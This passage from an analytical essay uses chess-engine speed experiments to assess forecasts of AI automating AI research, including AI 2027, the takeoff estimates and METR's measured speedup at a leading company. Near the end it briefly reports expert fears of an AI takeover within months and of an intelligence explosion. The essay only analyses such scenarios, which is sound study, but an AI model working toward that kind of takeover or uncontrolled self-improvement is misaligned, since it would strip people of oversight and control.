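The last two rows are the most relevant to human-level AI. In them, a champion rated 2,850 would reach between 3,110 and 3,375, far above any person who has ever played. The best engines are rated above 3,500, so as far as the two scales can be compared, the accelerated champion would still lose to free software on an ordinary computer. Both rows extrapolate beyond the data, and if the gains shrink by a fixed number of points instead, the total gain is only about 100 points.

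Chess ratings also don't measure the simplest use of speed, which is doing more work. A person who thinks 50 times faster could play 50 games in the time of one, each as well as before. Their rating would not change, but for most kinds of work, 50 times the output at the same quality would be very valuable.

### What chess leaves out

A chess engine never has to wait for anything except its own calculations. Researchers wait for experiments. If waiting takes up a share w of a project, and everything else goes 50 times faster, the whole project speeds up by

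1 / (w + (1 − w)/50)

With no waiting, the overall speedup is 50 times. It falls to 8.5 times if waiting takes up a tenth of the original time, and to just under 2 times if waiting takes up half.

Faster thinking would help some fields much more than others. Yudkowsky guesses that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time, while in pure mathematics thinking is almost the only limit. For the fields in between, he points out that most laboratories shut down overnight so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people rather than instruments limit the pace. Faster researchers would also invest in faster instruments, but those take time to build.

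AI research is somewhere in the middle. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* explains that researchers test an idea by training a new model and seeing whether it improves. A chess engine can try a capture in its search in about a microsecond and compute the resulting position exactly. Researchers have no equivalent simulator for training a model, and small test runs can mislead them, as they would have with the transformer.

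A commenter under Felten's post lists other ways chess is unusual. It involves no chance, both players see the whole board, they choose from a short list of moves, and everyone can tell who won. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that people adopted chess as a test of reasoning partly because it was easy to measure, and that chess turned out to be easier for computers than reasoning in general. Extra speed helps less when nobody can tell whether an idea was good, because the fast thinker can't check its work.

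That matters for how far AI's recent progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, and cites progress in fields with checkable answers as a main reason. Much of AI research produces scores that a program can check, but deciding which scores are worth improving is less like chess.

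All of these omissions would lead forecasters to overestimate the value of speed, but another would lead them to underestimate it. In self-play matches between fast and slow engines, each engine starts every game with the same knowledge. Researchers learn as they go, and each discovery makes others possible. Yudkowsky argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries that had to happen in order, so a group that thinks 50 times faster could get through many more steps each year.

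### Speed and quality in recent forecasts

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, supply the estimates behind it, and they separate speed from quality unusually clearly. They imagine a company whose AI researchers are all as good as its best person, work 30 times faster, and are 30 times as numerous as the human staff. They then estimate what each change does to the pace of progress in software:

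| Change | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 times |
| 30 times as many researchers | 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 times |
| Copies share the same blind spots | roughly halves it |
| All together | about 26 times |

The first row accounts for limited computing power. Researchers who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut the researchers' progress in each of those hours to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so overall they would progress about 7 times as fast (22% of 30).

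That estimate rests on little evidence. Six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and their median answer was 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought work at the leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolated from there. Extrapolating from 60% would give a factor of about 14 instead of 7. They also tried adding up the separate ways such AI might help, which gave a total speedup of 417, but they rejected that as too high and settled on 25.

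Chess provides no test of the 7, because an engine thinks by testing moves, and no chess experiment speeds up the player's thinking while holding fixed the number of positions it can look at. The modest return on extra copies is consistent with a chess experiment in which several copies of o4-mini proposed moves and barely improved on one copy, though a research project has more separate jobs to hand out than a chess game does.

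Speed contributes more than quality in this table, contrary to Yudkowsky's ranking, but only because the table stops at the level of the best human. For the next stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland keep the same requirements for speed and numbers but make the researchers much better than any person, which raises the estimate from 25 to 250. They assume quality has a lot of room to improve, and that perfect judgement about which experiments to run might yield at least 1,000 times as much progress as the best human's.

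Chess tells us the most about this assumption, because choosing experiments resembles choosing which moves to search. In chess, the best people turned out to be far from the limit, and a better network could replace a great deal of searching. At the higher level of play, Braun's large network needed only about a hundredth as many searches as the small one. So a 1,000-fold advantage from judgement isn't outlandish. But chess networks learned their judgement from billions of positions that each took very little computation to evaluate. If each example requires training a model, AI may acquire good judgement about experiments much more slowly, even if the room for improvement is just as large.

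The same group later put more weight on quality. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), faster coding matters less as computing for experiments becomes the bottleneck, and the quickest takeoffs come from improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Whether growth accelerates depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Chess gives some support to the model's emphasis on taste, because it shows that judgement and search can substitute for each other, but it provides no data on how quickly an AI's research taste improves.

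Sceptics reply that a shortage of computing power will hold back everything. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, defenders of the AI 2027 scenario say smarter researchers will use the available computing power more efficiently, and the sceptics answer that finding those efficiencies takes experiments, which also use computing power.

AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to get around the deadlock by running the speedup backwards. It compares three imaginary companies:

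| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median | mixed | world-class |

The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If dividing research time by a large factor does so much harm, multiplying it by the same factor should do a lot of good. Anyone who thinks extra research time is nearly worthless has to explain why losing research time would be so harmful.

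This symmetry does not hold in chess. From a starting point of 100,000 nodes per move, slowing Houdini down 50-fold lowers its rating by about 1,300 points, while speeding it up 50-fold raises it by a little over 600. On any flattening curve, the loss from a slowdown is larger than the gain from an equal speedup. We have a second reason to expect an imbalance in companies, because a firm organised around one mix of people and computers will do badly at first with any other. The thought experiment is still a good argument that speed would achieve something, since 600 points is a lot, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

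Forethought usually measures software progress with a compute multiplier, which in chess depends on the level of play. A forecast that extends one such trend through a period of very rapid progress assumes that the choice of level matters little. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* instead draws on estimates from five current or former employees of leading AI companies. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, who used the estimates, the five considered a company with 30 copies of every employee working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5.

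By late 2026 forecasters had evidence from a real AI company rather than imaginary ones. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of that at under 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

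Others reacted the same way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and is calling for a pause. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that in August 2026 AI did 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It predicts that any intelligence explosion would start with a larger workforce, as a few thousand human researchers gain the equivalent of millions more.

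METR's figure is much more relevant to these forecasts than anything in chess, because it concerns AI research itself. But it is a single rate for a whole company, and it doesn't distinguish AI that writes code faster from AI that chooses better experiments. Gains from faster coding should shrink as experiments take up a larger share of the time, as in the formula for waiting. Better choices would make each experiment more useful, and in chess the gains from better choices held up well as the amount of search grew.
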